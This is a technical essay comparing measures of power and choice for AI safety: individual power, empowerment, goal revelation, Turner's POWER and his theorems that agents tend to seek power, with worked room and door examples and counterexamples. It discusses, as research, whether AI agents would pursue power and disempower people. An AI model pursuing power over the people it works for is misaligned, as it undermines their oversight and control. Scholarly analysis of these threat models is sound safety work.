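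The two rooms rank differently under the same two kinds of goal. If the agent wants exactly one of the four places, the four doors at 0.7 score 0.7 and the two certain doors score 0.5. If it only wants to avoid one place, the certain doors score 1 and the four doors score 0.9. Sher ranks one menu above another only if all neutral judges agree, so on his account neither room gives more freedom. The two certain doors can be ranked against the coin-toss doors. The better of two averages is never higher than the average found by pairing items across the two groups and taking the better of each pair, so no neutral judge scores the coin-toss doors higher.

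### Is reliability part of power, or a matter of taste?

The exponent ζ in individual power determines how much reliability counts. With ζ = 1 and single places as goals, individual power is the logarithm of summed reachability. The axiom of reliability preference rules this out by requiring power to rise when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which forces ζ above 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the axiom and allow ζ = 1, noting that small values of ζ favour breadth and large values favour peak capability.

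Under the axiom, a person's power can rise even as she becomes less likely to get what she wants. Suppose a student has a 0.9 chance of qualifying as a nurse if she tries, and a 0.3 chance of qualifying as a surgeon if she tries that instead. If her chance as a nurse rises to 1 and her chance as a surgeon falls to 0.2, the sum of squares rises from 0.90 to 1.04, so her power rises. But if she wants to be a surgeon, her chance of becoming one has fallen by a third.

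A critic might say that the exponent describes an attitude to risk, not power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes a ζ above 1 as "risk aversion or a preference for reliability", and compares the formula to rank-dependent utility theory, in which people weigh probabilities unevenly. It chooses a ζ above 1 so that an AI system guided by the measure has an incentive to reduce uncertainty. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* assumes instead that agents maximise expected utility. For such an agent, a 0.7 chance of a prize is worth 0.7 times as much as the prize, so there is no reason to square the chance.

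Bervoets, by contrast, treats uncertainty as a loss of control in *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*. When other people's choices affect what happens to someone, she loses the control that we assume when we simply list her options. Bervoets proposes comparing situations by the strategy in each that leaves the fewest outcomes open. By this criterion, the two certain doors beat the four unreliable ones, because choosing a certain door leaves one outcome open, while choosing an unreliable one leaves four. But a locked cell also leaves only one outcome open, so the criterion needs to be combined with some measure of choice.

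Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, separates control from value. Given certain axioms about how a policy maker ranks games, a game's score is the expected value of its outcomes plus a measure of freedom, which is the mutual information between the players' strategies and their outcomes. If unreliability makes strategies harder to tell apart by their outcomes, it lowers the freedom term, whatever the players' attitudes to risk.

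A cautious person and a gambler who face the same four doors seem equally powerful, although the cautious person would pay more to have the doors repaired. This is one reason to keep personal attitudes out of a measure of power. If they are equally powerful, ζ should not vary with a person's taste for risk, so its value needs some other justification.

### Why two?

Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 appeals to symmetry. Suppose there are k possible outcomes. If a person can bring about any of them for certain, her individual power is log2 k. If the same outcome happens whatever she does, it is 0. If chance picks one of the outcomes with equal probability whatever she does, it is (1 − ζ) × log2 k. They interpret the first case as the person being all-powerful and nature powerless, and the last as the reverse. The last score should then be the negative of the first, which requires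 ζ = 2. They add that this value simplifies a related formula for empowerment and connects individual power to collision entropy, an established measure of uncertainty.

The symmetry argument assumes that someone whose outcome a lottery decides has less power than someone whose outcome is fixed. Neither person can change her outcome. Empowerment is 0 bits and POWER with independent uniform rewards is 1/2 in both cases.

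A sharper counterexample to ζ = 2 compares two rooms. The first has a single door, which always leads to the cellar. The second has a door to the garden and a door to the cellar, each of which works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to the other place. Only the person in the second room can influence where she ends up. But with the garden and the cellar as goals, the first room scores 1² = 1 and the second 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, so the person with no choice has slightly more individual power. Summed reachability, POWER and empowerment all rank the second room higher, as would individual power with ζ = 1.5.

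In another case, ζ = 2 seems to give reliability too little weight. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options to offer a person who makes more mistakes when she has more options. She picks the option she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β measures how accurately she chooses. Her individual power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer 19 options, and she would get the one she wants only 53% of the time. With ζ = 3, it would offer about 10 options, and she would get the one she wants 69% of the time. With ζ = 1, adding options would always increase her power.

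### Adding a penalty to empowerment

Empowerment can also be modified to penalise unreliability as such. Heitzig and Potham define an entropy-regularised version:

E_ζ = the maximum, over all probability distributions on actions, of I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) × H(S′ | A).

The extra term subtracts the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. With ζ = 1 the term disappears, leaving ordinary empowerment. With ζ = 2, the two certain doors score 1 bit and the coin-toss doors score 0, so the modified measure meets the strong requirement in this case, where ordinary empowerment gave a tie.

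The penalty is severe, though. The two doors that work nine times in ten score only 0.06 bits, and the four doors at 0.7 score −0.71. Two doors that work less than about 89% of the time score below 0, the score of an agent with only one possible outcome.

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never lower than this modified empowerment if each final outcome is a goal and the person always takes the best action. In the examples above, the two are equal for the certain doors and the coin-toss doors but differ greatly for the others. Individual power can be lower if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce it but not the modified empowerment of her room.

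## Can power be measured without assuming any goals?

The requirement here is that an agent's power should not depend on what it happens to want. The formula is designed to meet this requirement, which is why the student's individual power could rise in the example of the two careers even though she became less likely to enter the profession she wanted. The prisoner who likes her cell illustrated one reason for the requirement. Another is that an assistant trying to protect someone's power often has to do so without knowing what she wants.

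The requirement has at least three readings, and a measure can meet one while failing another:

- Goal-free: the formula contains no goals at all.
- Independent of the actual goal: the formula may contain goals, but the score is the same whichever of them the agent holds.
- Even-handed: the formula gives every possible goal the same weight.

Reachability and empowerment are goal-free, so they are also independent of the actual goal. Individual power uses a list of goals but is independent of the actual one. It is even-handed among the listed goals because one of its axioms is neutrality to goal labels. Heitzig and Potham want the list to cover a wide variety of possible human goals, but someone still has to write it. POWER is also independent of the actual goal, but as it stands it is neither goal-free nor even-handed, because it uses a distribution over goals that the analyst can skew toward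 any of them.

### Giving the off state the highest score

Turner and colleagues point out that some goal distributions give the maximum POWER even to a dead end. Suppose the two-door room also has a switch that turns the agent off permanently, and all the weight is on one goal, which gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 otherwise. The off state then has a POWER of 1, while the garden has 0, because an agent there can never reach the switch.

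Less extreme distributions can also produce odd rankings. Suppose a distribution gives a weight of w to the goal of being off and spreads the rest over independent uniform rewards. The off state's POWER is then w + (1 − w)/2. The original two-door room, which has no switch, has a POWER of 2/3 × (1 − w). The off state scores higher when w exceeds 1/7.

The score does not depend on the agent's actual goal in any of these cases. An analyst could dismiss the distributions as absurd, but that would be a judgement about which goals deserve weight.

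### Where the weights come from

Alexander Turner, lead author of the work on POWER, faced this objection after a short talk posted on the forum LessWrong under his username, TurnTrout. A questioner, habryka, pointed out that averaging over a space of goals requires first deciding how to weight them. If the sampled goals were strange ones that favour being unable to do things, he said, the agents would only want to shut themselves off, and the link between goals and power would disappear.

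Turner replied that a model with finitely many states has a natural default, the maximum-entropy (most spread-out) distribution over reward functions. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this means drawing each state's reward independently and uniformly, as in the worked examples here. Alternatively, one can assume only that the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same distribution. Both choices treat all states alike, and Turner thinks either one recovers the ordinary notion of power without much information about which goals are reasonable. He conceded that it is unclear what the maximum-entropy distribution over infinitely many utility functions would be, and that his theorems covered only finite models.

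The reply answers the charge that the weights are arbitrary, at least for small models, but leaves two difficulties. First, treating states alike does not settle how menus rank. Sher's two judges favoured no outcome in advance, yet they ranked the same pair of menus in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues do have other comparisons, though, that hold for most distributions and so need no single set of weights. Second, the default is a strong assumption about goals. In the room with the off switch, it implies that a third of all possible goals are best served by being off. That may fairly express ignorance about an unknown machine, but it describes people poorly.

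Turner had some practical reason to trust random goals. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, he described attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its assigned one. In the first experiments, these other goals were randomly generated reward functions. The method seemed to preserve the agent's ability to do what its designers really wanted, although nobody had told the agent what that was. In larger environments, a single random goal was enough for good performance. Turner's informal explanation was that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. An agent that dies can achieve neither of two goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. He had no formal explanation when he wrote the paper.

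If abilities always rose and fell together, the choice of weights and the decision to leave goals out would hardly matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study what happens when abilities do not change together.

### How much behaviour reveals about a goal

In their model, a person and a robot assistant act side by side for a fixed number of steps. The person pursues one of N candidate goals, and the robot does not know which. The trajectory is the sequence of states that results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory ξ:

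Rev = H(G) − H(G | ξ).

Revelation is how much an observer who watches the trajectory learns, on average, about the person's goal. An observer who initially considers all N goals equally likely has log2 N bits of uncertainty, so revelation cannot exceed log2 N bits. If the person would behave the same way whatever her goal, revelation is 0.

Revelation lies between individual power and empowerment in a chain of bounds:

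floor computed from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information generated by the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

The upper end of the chain holds because empowerment is defined as a maximum over all the ways the person could choose her actions. Her real behaviour is one of those ways, so the information it generates cannot exceed the maximum. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that covers the whole trajectory and lets the person react to what she sees. Ordinary mutual information would also count the influence of what she sees on what she does, so they instead measure, at each step, how much her actions so far improve an observer's prediction of the next state when he already knows the earlier states.

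The middle step holds because the person's goal can affect the trajectory only through her actions, so the trajectory cannot carry more information about her goal than her actions generate. The difference between these two amounts of information comes from randomness in her behaviour that her goal doesn't explain, such as exploration. The two are equal if her goal fully determines how she acts in each situation.

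For the floor, imagine an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. He is right at least as often as she succeeds. If I is her individual power, her average success rate is at least 2^I / N, so his error rate is at most e = 1 − 2^I / N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this error rate into a limit on his remaining uncertainty, which gives

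floor = log2 N − h(e) − e × log2(N − 1),

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. If e is no better than the error rate of a blind guess, the floor is 0. The argument requires that the goals be equally likely beforehand and that no trajectory satisfy two of them.

The person from the previous section attains either of two goals with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in a common failure state. Her goal revelation and empowerment are both 0.9 bits, but the chain's floor is only 0.53 bits with an exponent of ζ = 1, where e is 0.1, and 0.30 bits with ζ = 2, where e is 0.19. If her failures led to the other goal's outcome instead, revelation would be 0.53 bits, so the floor for ζ = 1 cannot be raised without knowing how she fails.

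An assistant that increases a person's individual power also raises the guaranteed minimum of revelation. High revelation does not guarantee individual power, because revelation can be high while the person never gets what she wants. Empowerment can be high while revelation is 0.

### Control over things that don't matter

In the counterexample to empowerment, a person is in a hub with four rooms around it and a board of seven switches. Each of her four possible goals is to be in a particular room, and the switches are irrelevant to all four. At each of three steps, she can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The robot can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

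With the switches working, she can flip any of the seven switches or wait, so she has eight distinguishable choices at each step. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. With the doors open, she can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would lock the doors, and she could then achieve none of her goals.

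The table compares these scores with others. The first two rows come from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from the definitions. For POWER, γ is near 1.

| Measure | Switches work, doors locked | Doors open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole trajectory | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment, state after three steps | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
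| Individual power, four rooms as goals | minus infinity | 2 bits |
| Individual power, every state as a goal | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform reward for every state | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The third row uses the original definition of empowerment, which depends only on the final state, and the ranking is the same. The gap also has no upper limit. With 100 switches and ten steps, whole-trajectory empowerment would be about 66.6 bits for the board and 5.4 bits for the rooms.

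The person could use the board to signal which room she wants, but that would convey at most 2 bits, enough to identify her goal completely, and she would still be unable to enter the room.

The last two rows show that a measure can include goals and still fail. POWER, which has goals in its formula, ranks the useless board above the open doors even with the neutral distribution that Turner recommends. There are 128 possible patterns of switches and only five places to stand, so if every pattern is as likely to matter as every place, the board offers far more. Individual power is right with the four rooms as goals but wrong with every state as a goal. The scores are right only when the analyst specifies that the rooms matter and the switches don't.

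The example therefore depends on a particular list of goals. If the switches controlled the lighting for a theatre and the person were a lighting designer, the board might give her more power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that a different list gives different numbers, but reply that human goals are usually few and coarse compared with the situations in which people pursue them. For example, we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. In such settings, an assistant that maximises empowerment has many irrelevant details to control. This is a concern for several research groups that have proposed such assistants or have used the variety of states a person can reach as a stand-in for empowerment.

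### Crossed wires

Goal revelation depends on the goals, yet it is no better as a target for an assistant. Suppose someone rewires the interface of the earlier person with two goals and a success rate of 0.9, so that pursuing either goal brings about the outcome of the other. An observer who knows about the rewiring can tell as much as before about what she was after, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment is also 0.9 bits, because the formula does not depend on which button has which effect. But she now never attains her goal, so her individual power falls to minus infinity and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

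Mutual information measures whether different goals lead to different outcomes, and any consistent relabelling of the outcomes leaves it unchanged. This matters when the labels stand for what a person wants, but not when an agent invents its own goals to practise different skills, since it can attach the labels afterwards. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already observed, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, that randomly permuting the keys on an assistive device leaves the information from key presses to the next state unchanged. Their remedy relied on the assumption that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface.

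As with the swapped door signs, a person who discovers the crossing can press the other button, and her success rate returns to 0.9. So the example is a counterexample only if power depends on what a person would actually achieve with her present understanding. If power is what she could achieve with full knowledge of how everything worked, the rewired interface doesn't change her power, and empowerment gives the right answer.

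Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a floor that can be estimated from records of real use, which does not require goals to exclude one another. It needs two numbers. One is the rate P at which people attain the goal they were pursuing. The other is the average number K of candidate goals that a session satisfies, whether or not anyone intended them, so that K / N is the rate at which a randomly chosen goal would be satisfied by accident. Goal revelation is then at least

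P × log2(P / (K / N)) + (1 − P) × log2((1 − P) / (1 − K / N)).

Suppose there are ten candidate goals, people attain theirs in 80% of sessions, and an average session satisfies two. The accidental rate is then 0.2, and revelation is at least 1.2 bits out of a possible 3.3. If people never attain their goal but each session still satisfies two others, the formula gives 0.32 bits, because systematic failure is also informative. Anyone who uses it to monitor how much power people keep therefore has to check whether the attainment rate P is above or below the accidental rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the measure should be used only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

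### How often the measures agree

The switchboard and the crossed wires are designed to make the measures disagree. To see how the measures behave without such a design, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was also a candidate goal. They drew each action's outcome probabilities at random, with all combinations equally likely. The person made a single choice and always took the action most likely to bring about her goal. The researchers computed individual power with ζ = 1 and no discounting.

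The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Goal revelation was far below its ceiling of 2.32 bits, mostly because the actions were so unreliable that different ones often led to the same outcome. In a third of the states, two goals also shared the same best action, so they would be impossible to tell apart even if actions were perfectly reliable.

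The floor rises with individual power, so the two rank states in the same order, and comparing the other measures with the floor also compares them with individual power. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since two random picks among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

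Agreement across whole rankings was weaker. Empowerment and the floor put two randomly chosen states from the same environment in the same order about 79% of the time (the average Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.58). Rankings also diverged more as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

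These figures are probably a best case for goal-free measures. Every outcome in the simulation was somebody's possible goal, and no wires were crossed, so neither of the two failures could occur. The figures don't measure how often real interfaces resemble the switchboard.

### Preparing for an unknown reward

Defenders of empowerment have long suggested that an agent with high empowerment is well prepared for whatever task comes next. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this claim and show how much it depends on the distribution of tasks.

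In this set-up, the agent has a set of skills, meaning policies that it can commit to. It learns a reward function, then chooses the skill that does best under it. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the basic case, variance equal to the number of states. Since rewards average 0, an agent with only one skill would get 0 on average. Let J be the average reward of an agent that chooses its skill after learning the rewards. J is closely related to POWER, which also averages the value of the best option over random goals.

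This distribution is isotropic, meaning it has the same spread in every direction. A reward function can be represented as a vector with one coordinate for each state, and this vector is equally likely to point in any direction. So no state, and no contrast between groups of states, is more likely to matter than any other.

Ji and colleagues prove that J is then at least about 0.34 for every bit of information that the choice of skill carries about the future state. They first show that if the skills carry many bits, the futures they lead to must lie far from the average future. They then show that if some skill's future lies far from the average, a reward pointing in a random direction will often give that skill and the average one very different values.

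For the two-door room, counting only the garden and the cellar as states, empowerment is 1 bit, the guarantee is 0.34 and J is 0.80. The guarantee becomes looser as the number of options grows. With 16 reliable doors to 16 places, the guarantee is 1.4, while J is about 7.1.

Even with a lower bound, the state with more empowerment can have the lower J. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a state with two clearly separate skills has more empowerment but a lower J than one with three overlapping skills. The two certain doors from the previous section also have more empowerment than the four doors at 0.7, but their J is 1.13, compared with 1.24 for the four.

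Without isotropy, even the bound can fail. If the rewards vary less in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance. If that variance is a hundredth of what it was, the guarantee falls to a tenth. If it is 0, there is no guarantee. Imagine a thousand reliable doors to a thousand places, with an empowerment of almost 10 bits, and suppose that every goal in the distribution rewards all thousand places equally. The rewards may vary enormously from one goal to the next, but the choice of door never makes any difference, and J is 0. (Ji and colleagues find a similar failure for smooth rewards in continuous spaces, where empowerment can be unlimited.)

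The switchboard is an anisotropic case of this kind. The person's goals differ in which room they favour but not in which pattern of switches they favour, while nearly all the available control is over the patterns.

### What neutrality between goals assumes

An isotropic distribution over goals is even-handed, but using one still assumes that every distinction in the model is as likely to matter as every other. A goal-free measure relies on a similar but less explicit assumption. Empowerment, for example, counts every difference that an observer can detect, whether or not anybody could care about it.

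Under the axiom of label neutrality, which treats all goals on a list alike, a person who can obtain food with probability 0.9 and a cinema ticket with probability 0.3 has as much individual power as someone with the two chances reversed. Heitzig and Potham could add more goals that depend on being fed, which would raise the first person's score relative to the second's, but choosing which goals to list would then amount to weighting them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot that maximises individual power can game the choice of its goal family.

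The alternative is to specify which goals count, as Jones and Sugden did in asking which options a reasonable person might prefer. The measure is then neither goal-free nor even-handed between goals, but the score still doesn't depend on what the agent itself wants, so the contented prisoner still counts as powerless. How much this loss matters depends on whose power we are measuring. For a machine whose goals nobody knows, a flat distribution over goals may be the best way to represent our ignorance. For people, we already know that almost everyone wants food and hardly anyone cares about the pattern on a switchboard, and maximizing a measure that ignores this will sometimes require locking the doors.

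## Comparisons of power that hold for most goals

One way to avoid choosing weights for goals is to rank one situation above another only if it is at least as good for every goal. Few pairs of situations pass this test. Turner and colleagues relax it by requiring the higher-ranked situation to be at least as good for most goals.

### Agreement among all goals

An agent's options in an MDP are its visit distributions, and the strict comparison becomes a question of geometry once they are on a common scale. As in POWER, leave out the starting state and rescale the rest so that it adds up to 1. Each option then gives the share of the agent's discounted future that it will spend in each place. The two-door room has the options (1, 0) and (0, 1), for garden and cellar. If G is the set of options, the value of a situation for a goal with rewards r is

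h(r) = the maximum, over options g in G, of the sum, over states s, of g(s) × r(s).

Mathematicians call h the support function of G. POWER is the average of h(r) over the goal distribution.

The convex hull of G contains every weighted average of its options, which an agent can obtain by picking a policy at random before it starts. Situation X is at least as good as situation Y for every goal exactly when the convex hull of X's options contains all of Y's options. The proof has two parts:

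- If the hull contains Y's options, each of them is a weighted average of X's options. An average is never worth more than the best item in it, so X does at least as well for any goal.
- If Y has an option outside the hull, the hyperplane separation theorem guarantees a flat surface with that option on one side and the whole hull on the other. The direction perpendicular to the surface is a reward function for which the option is worth more than anything X offers.

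*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the same theorem to show that enlarging an agent's set of lotteries always gives some goals a better result.

Most pairs fail the test, as the holders of different keys did. A room with a thousand doors does not rank above a room with one door if that door leads somewhere none of the thousand do. A small difference in timing can also prevent a ranking. Suppose a corridor leads only to the two-door room, and γ is 0.9. An agent in the corridor will spend a tenth of its discounted future in the room, but an agent already in the room has to leave at once. A goal that rewards only being in the room therefore favours the corridor. If the agent could also stay in the room as long as it liked, the room would be at least as good as the corridor for every goal.

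*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* predicts that real choices will rarely, if ever, pass such a test, since nearly every action rules something out. Some idealised cases do pass. Staying alive is at least as good as dying if a living agent can, by doing nothing, produce the same lottery over outcomes as its death would. Free information also passes, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

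The statistician David Blackwell proved a similar theorem about experiments in the early 1950s. One experiment is at least as useful as another to every decision maker exactly when someone could reproduce the second experiment's results by adding noise to the first's. For example, a medical test that is right 90% of the time is at least as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because reversing one result in eight at random turns the better test into the worse one. But suppose one test detects every illness and gives a false alarm for half of healthy people, while another never gives a false alarm and misses half of illnesses. Neither can imitate the other, so which is better depends on whether a missed illness or a false alarm does more harm. In both theorems, one option is at least as good for everybody only if it can imitate the other, and many pairs have no ranking.

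### Letting permuted goals vote

Turner and colleagues start from any goal distribution and shuffle which states get which rewards. The set of all distributions this can produce is the orbit of the original one. Situation X has at least as much POWER as situation Y "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give X more POWER than Y as give Y more POWER than X.

Suppose X is the two-door room and Y is the attic, which has no exit. A goal can assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three places in six ways. The attic gets the 10 in two of them, and the room is better in the other four. If each goal instead rewards exactly one place, the room is better for two goals and the attic for one. If each goal rewards two places equally, the room is better for one goal and ties with the attic for the other two.

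The vote addresses the distributions that gave the off state maximum POWER. A distribution with all its weight on being off is in the same orbit as one with all its weight on the garden and one with all its weight on the cellar, so the off state wins only one of those three votes.

There are infinitely many orbits, so nobody can check them one by one. Turner and colleagues give a condition that settles the comparison in every orbit: X must contain a copy of Y. This means that some way of swapping states in pairs, leaving the others alone, turns each of Y's options into one of X's. Y's dominated options don't matter, since they never add to its value. For example, swapping the attic with the garden turns "stay in the attic" into "stay in the garden", which is one of the room's options. Turner and colleagues include the starting state in their definition, which makes it harder to satisfy, but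 the argument also works without it.

They prove that if X contains a copy of Y, X never loses the vote. Suppose Y has more POWER than X under some distribution P. Let P′ be the distribution that results from applying the swap to P. Then:

- X's POWER under P′ is at least Y's POWER under P, because X contains the swapped version of every option that Y has.
- Y's POWER under P′ is at most X's POWER under P, because the swap turns Y's options into some of X's.

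Since Y has more POWER than X under P, X has more than Y under P′. Every vote for Y is therefore paired with a vote for X. No two votes for Y are paired with the same vote for X, because repeating the swap on P′ gives back P. So X gets at least as many votes as Y. If X also has a non-dominated option that isn't among the copies, X gets strictly more votes than Y in at least one orbit.

When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling the rewards among states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. X therefore has at least as much POWER as Y under that joint distribution.

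### Larger majorities

The pairing argument guarantees only that, among goals that favour one side, at least half favour X. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a condition under which the majority is larger. The result covers any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. Suppose that each setting that leads to a choice from set A has n permutations that lead to a choice from set B, and that the resulting settings are all different. Then in every orbit, at least n settings favour B for each one that favours A.

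Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player survives to reach a cherry, or the player survives to reach an apple. If a utility function ranks death highest, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives two functions that favour survival, so these outnumber the functions that favour death by at least 2 to 1. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same reasoning gives a ratio of at least 4 to 1 against any one of five opening moves when the player greedily picks the move with the highest reward. The player does not have to be optimal. One that picks its ending at random also meets the condition, but one that does the same thing whatever its setting does not.

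The same swaps work for POWER. If the attic has more POWER under some distribution than a room with three reliable doors to other places, swapping the attic with each of those places in turn gives three distributions under which the room has more. The three are all different, since in each a different place has the highest average reward. So among the permuted versions of a distribution that give the attic and the room unequal POWER, the room has more in at least three quarters. Turner proves in his thesis that, given suitable permutations, if the margin is n to 1 and rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, a random goal agrees with the majority or is indifferent with a probability of at least n / (n + 1).

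### Votes that run in a circle

Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that their results hold only for pairs of states. In their main example, most distributions give a state on the left more power than the off state, and most give a state on the right more power than the one on the left. It doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order, because those that satisfy one comparison may not satisfy the other. If each comparison holds for three quarters of an orbit, both hold for at least half of it, but two bare majorities might have hardly any members in common.

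The majorities can even contradict each other. Suppose three chutes lead out of a building, and an agent at the top of one can only slide down it. The table gives the probability that each chute leads to each place.

| Place | Chute A | Chute B | Chute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cellar | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Attic | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If each goal is to reach exactly one place, A beats B by 2–1 on the garden and cellar goals, B beats C by 2–1 on the garden and attic goals, and C beats A by 2–1 on the cellar and attic goals. These comparisons form a cycle. Majority voting in elections can produce the same kind of cycle.

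This result holds in one orbit, but Turner and colleagues' relation has to hold in all of them. If each goal is instead to avoid one place, every result reverses and the circle runs the other way. The full relation therefore does not rank any two of these chutes, and the circle alone does not show that the relation is inconsistent.

But the full relation is not transitive either. A fourth chute, D, leads to the garden with probability 0.3, the cellar with 0.5 and the attic with 0.2. Swapping the garden and the cellar turns A into D, and swapping the cellar and the attic turns D into B, so D ties with both A and B in every orbit. If the relation were transitive, A and B would also tie in every orbit, but A beats B for most goals of reaching one particular place and loses to B for most goals of avoiding one.

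Turner conjectured in his thesis that the relation leaves some pairs unranked, and A and B are such a pair. He also conjectured that one state wins or ties in every orbit exactly when it has at least as much POWER under all continuous distributions with independent, identically distributed rewards. This second conjecture fails when outcomes are random, because A and B have equal POWER under every such distribution, yet neither wins or ties in every orbit.

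Turner's thesis uses a similar pair of lotteries to explain why a copy may only involve swaps. Moving three places around in a cycle turns A into B, but the pairing argument fails for such a cycle because applying it twice does not restore the original.

### What a random agent would choose

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* asks how likely an agent is to choose the more powerful of two situations if we know almost nothing about its goals. It defines a random agent as one that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. The agent picks at random between equally good options.

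If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. The paper also claims that a random agent is at least as likely to choose one situation as another if the first's lotteries include a relabelled version of the second's, with any relabelling of outcomes allowed. Chutes A and B are a counterexample. Each is a relabelled version of the other, so the claim implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either. But if nearly all the probability is on goals with exactly one desired place, a random agent chooses A about two times in three. The claim does hold if only swaps are allowed, as in Turner and colleagues' definition.

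The paper proves, without relying on relabelling, that no ranking of all possible situations can always match what random agents are more likely to choose. For three places, the proof compares two rooms. In the veto room, the agent rules out one place, and a coin toss decides between the other two. In the boost room, the agent gives one place a probability of 0.6, and the other two have 0.2 each. The table gives the agent's chance of success for two kinds of goal. It also gives the scores of several measures, calculated from their definitions with the settings used before.

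| Goal or measure | Veto room | Boost room |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, goal wants one place | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of success, goal is to avoid one place | 1 | 0.8 |
| POWER (independent uniform rewards) | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Empowerment, bits | 0.585 | 0.214 |
| Summed reachability | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2), bits | −0.415 | 0.111 |

An agent that is hard to please chooses the boost room, and one that is easy to please chooses the veto room. Both kinds of goal treat the three places alike. They rule out some utility functions, but these can be included with a tiny probability, which barely changes the choices. So for any complete ranking of the rooms, even one that declares a tie, some population of random agents will mostly choose against it.

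The orbit vote cannot rank the two rooms, because it is unanimous for the boost room in one orbit and for the veto room in another. The numerical measures disagree, with POWER and empowerment ranking the veto room first and summed reachability and individual power ranking the boost room first. The paper itself considers a measure that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give to that set. On this measure, the veto room scores 0.69 and the boost room 0.65.

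Sher's two judges, who treated outcomes alike but still disagreed about menus, showed that neutrality leaves some rankings open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds a link to behaviour, arguing that a definition of power that does not use facts about how a particular class of agents gets its goals will either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict choices.

The gaps matter less near the top of the scale. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can choose any lottery over outcomes, which is at least as good for every goal as any other situation. Being close to that position is nearly as good, because a slight change in the set of available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. The paper concludes that knowing agents want power is more informative about agents with a realistic chance of near-total control than about agents in a world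 with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

### More POWER, chosen less often

Even when two situations can be ranked, agents may not choose the one with more POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can move north or north-east. With γ = 1 and independent uniform rewards, north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to one with 2/3, yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of goals.

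In one example, an agent at the entrance of a building can go to a lounge or a hall. From the hall, it must go on to the garden or the cellar. In the lounge, it can stay for good or go on to the hall. Three permanent outcomes are open to it from the lounge and two from the hall, so the POWER scores are 3/4 and 2/3. But the lounge is the best of the three outcomes for only a third of goals. For the rest, stopping there delays the agent's arrival in the garden or the cellar.

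When agents value the future almost as much as the present, the lounge is also at least as good as the hall for every goal, apart from a small loss from the delay. So the strictest comparison does not predict this choice either. The delay decides the choice because most agents are otherwise indifferent between the two routes. If only final outcomes mattered and indifferent agents tossed a coin, as in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the third of agents that want the lounge and half of the others would go there, making 2/3 instead of 1/3.

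The conflict arises because the lounge leads to the hall. Turner and colleagues show that the two comparisons agree at a fork where each action leads to its own set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. With γ = 1, the action with more outcomes then tends to give more POWER and to be optimal. They think such forks are common where actions are irreversible.

### Objections to counting goals

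Thorstad (2024, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*) doubts that theorems like these support predictions that AI systems will disempower humanity. Several of his objections concern what we can conclude from a result that holds for most permuted goals.

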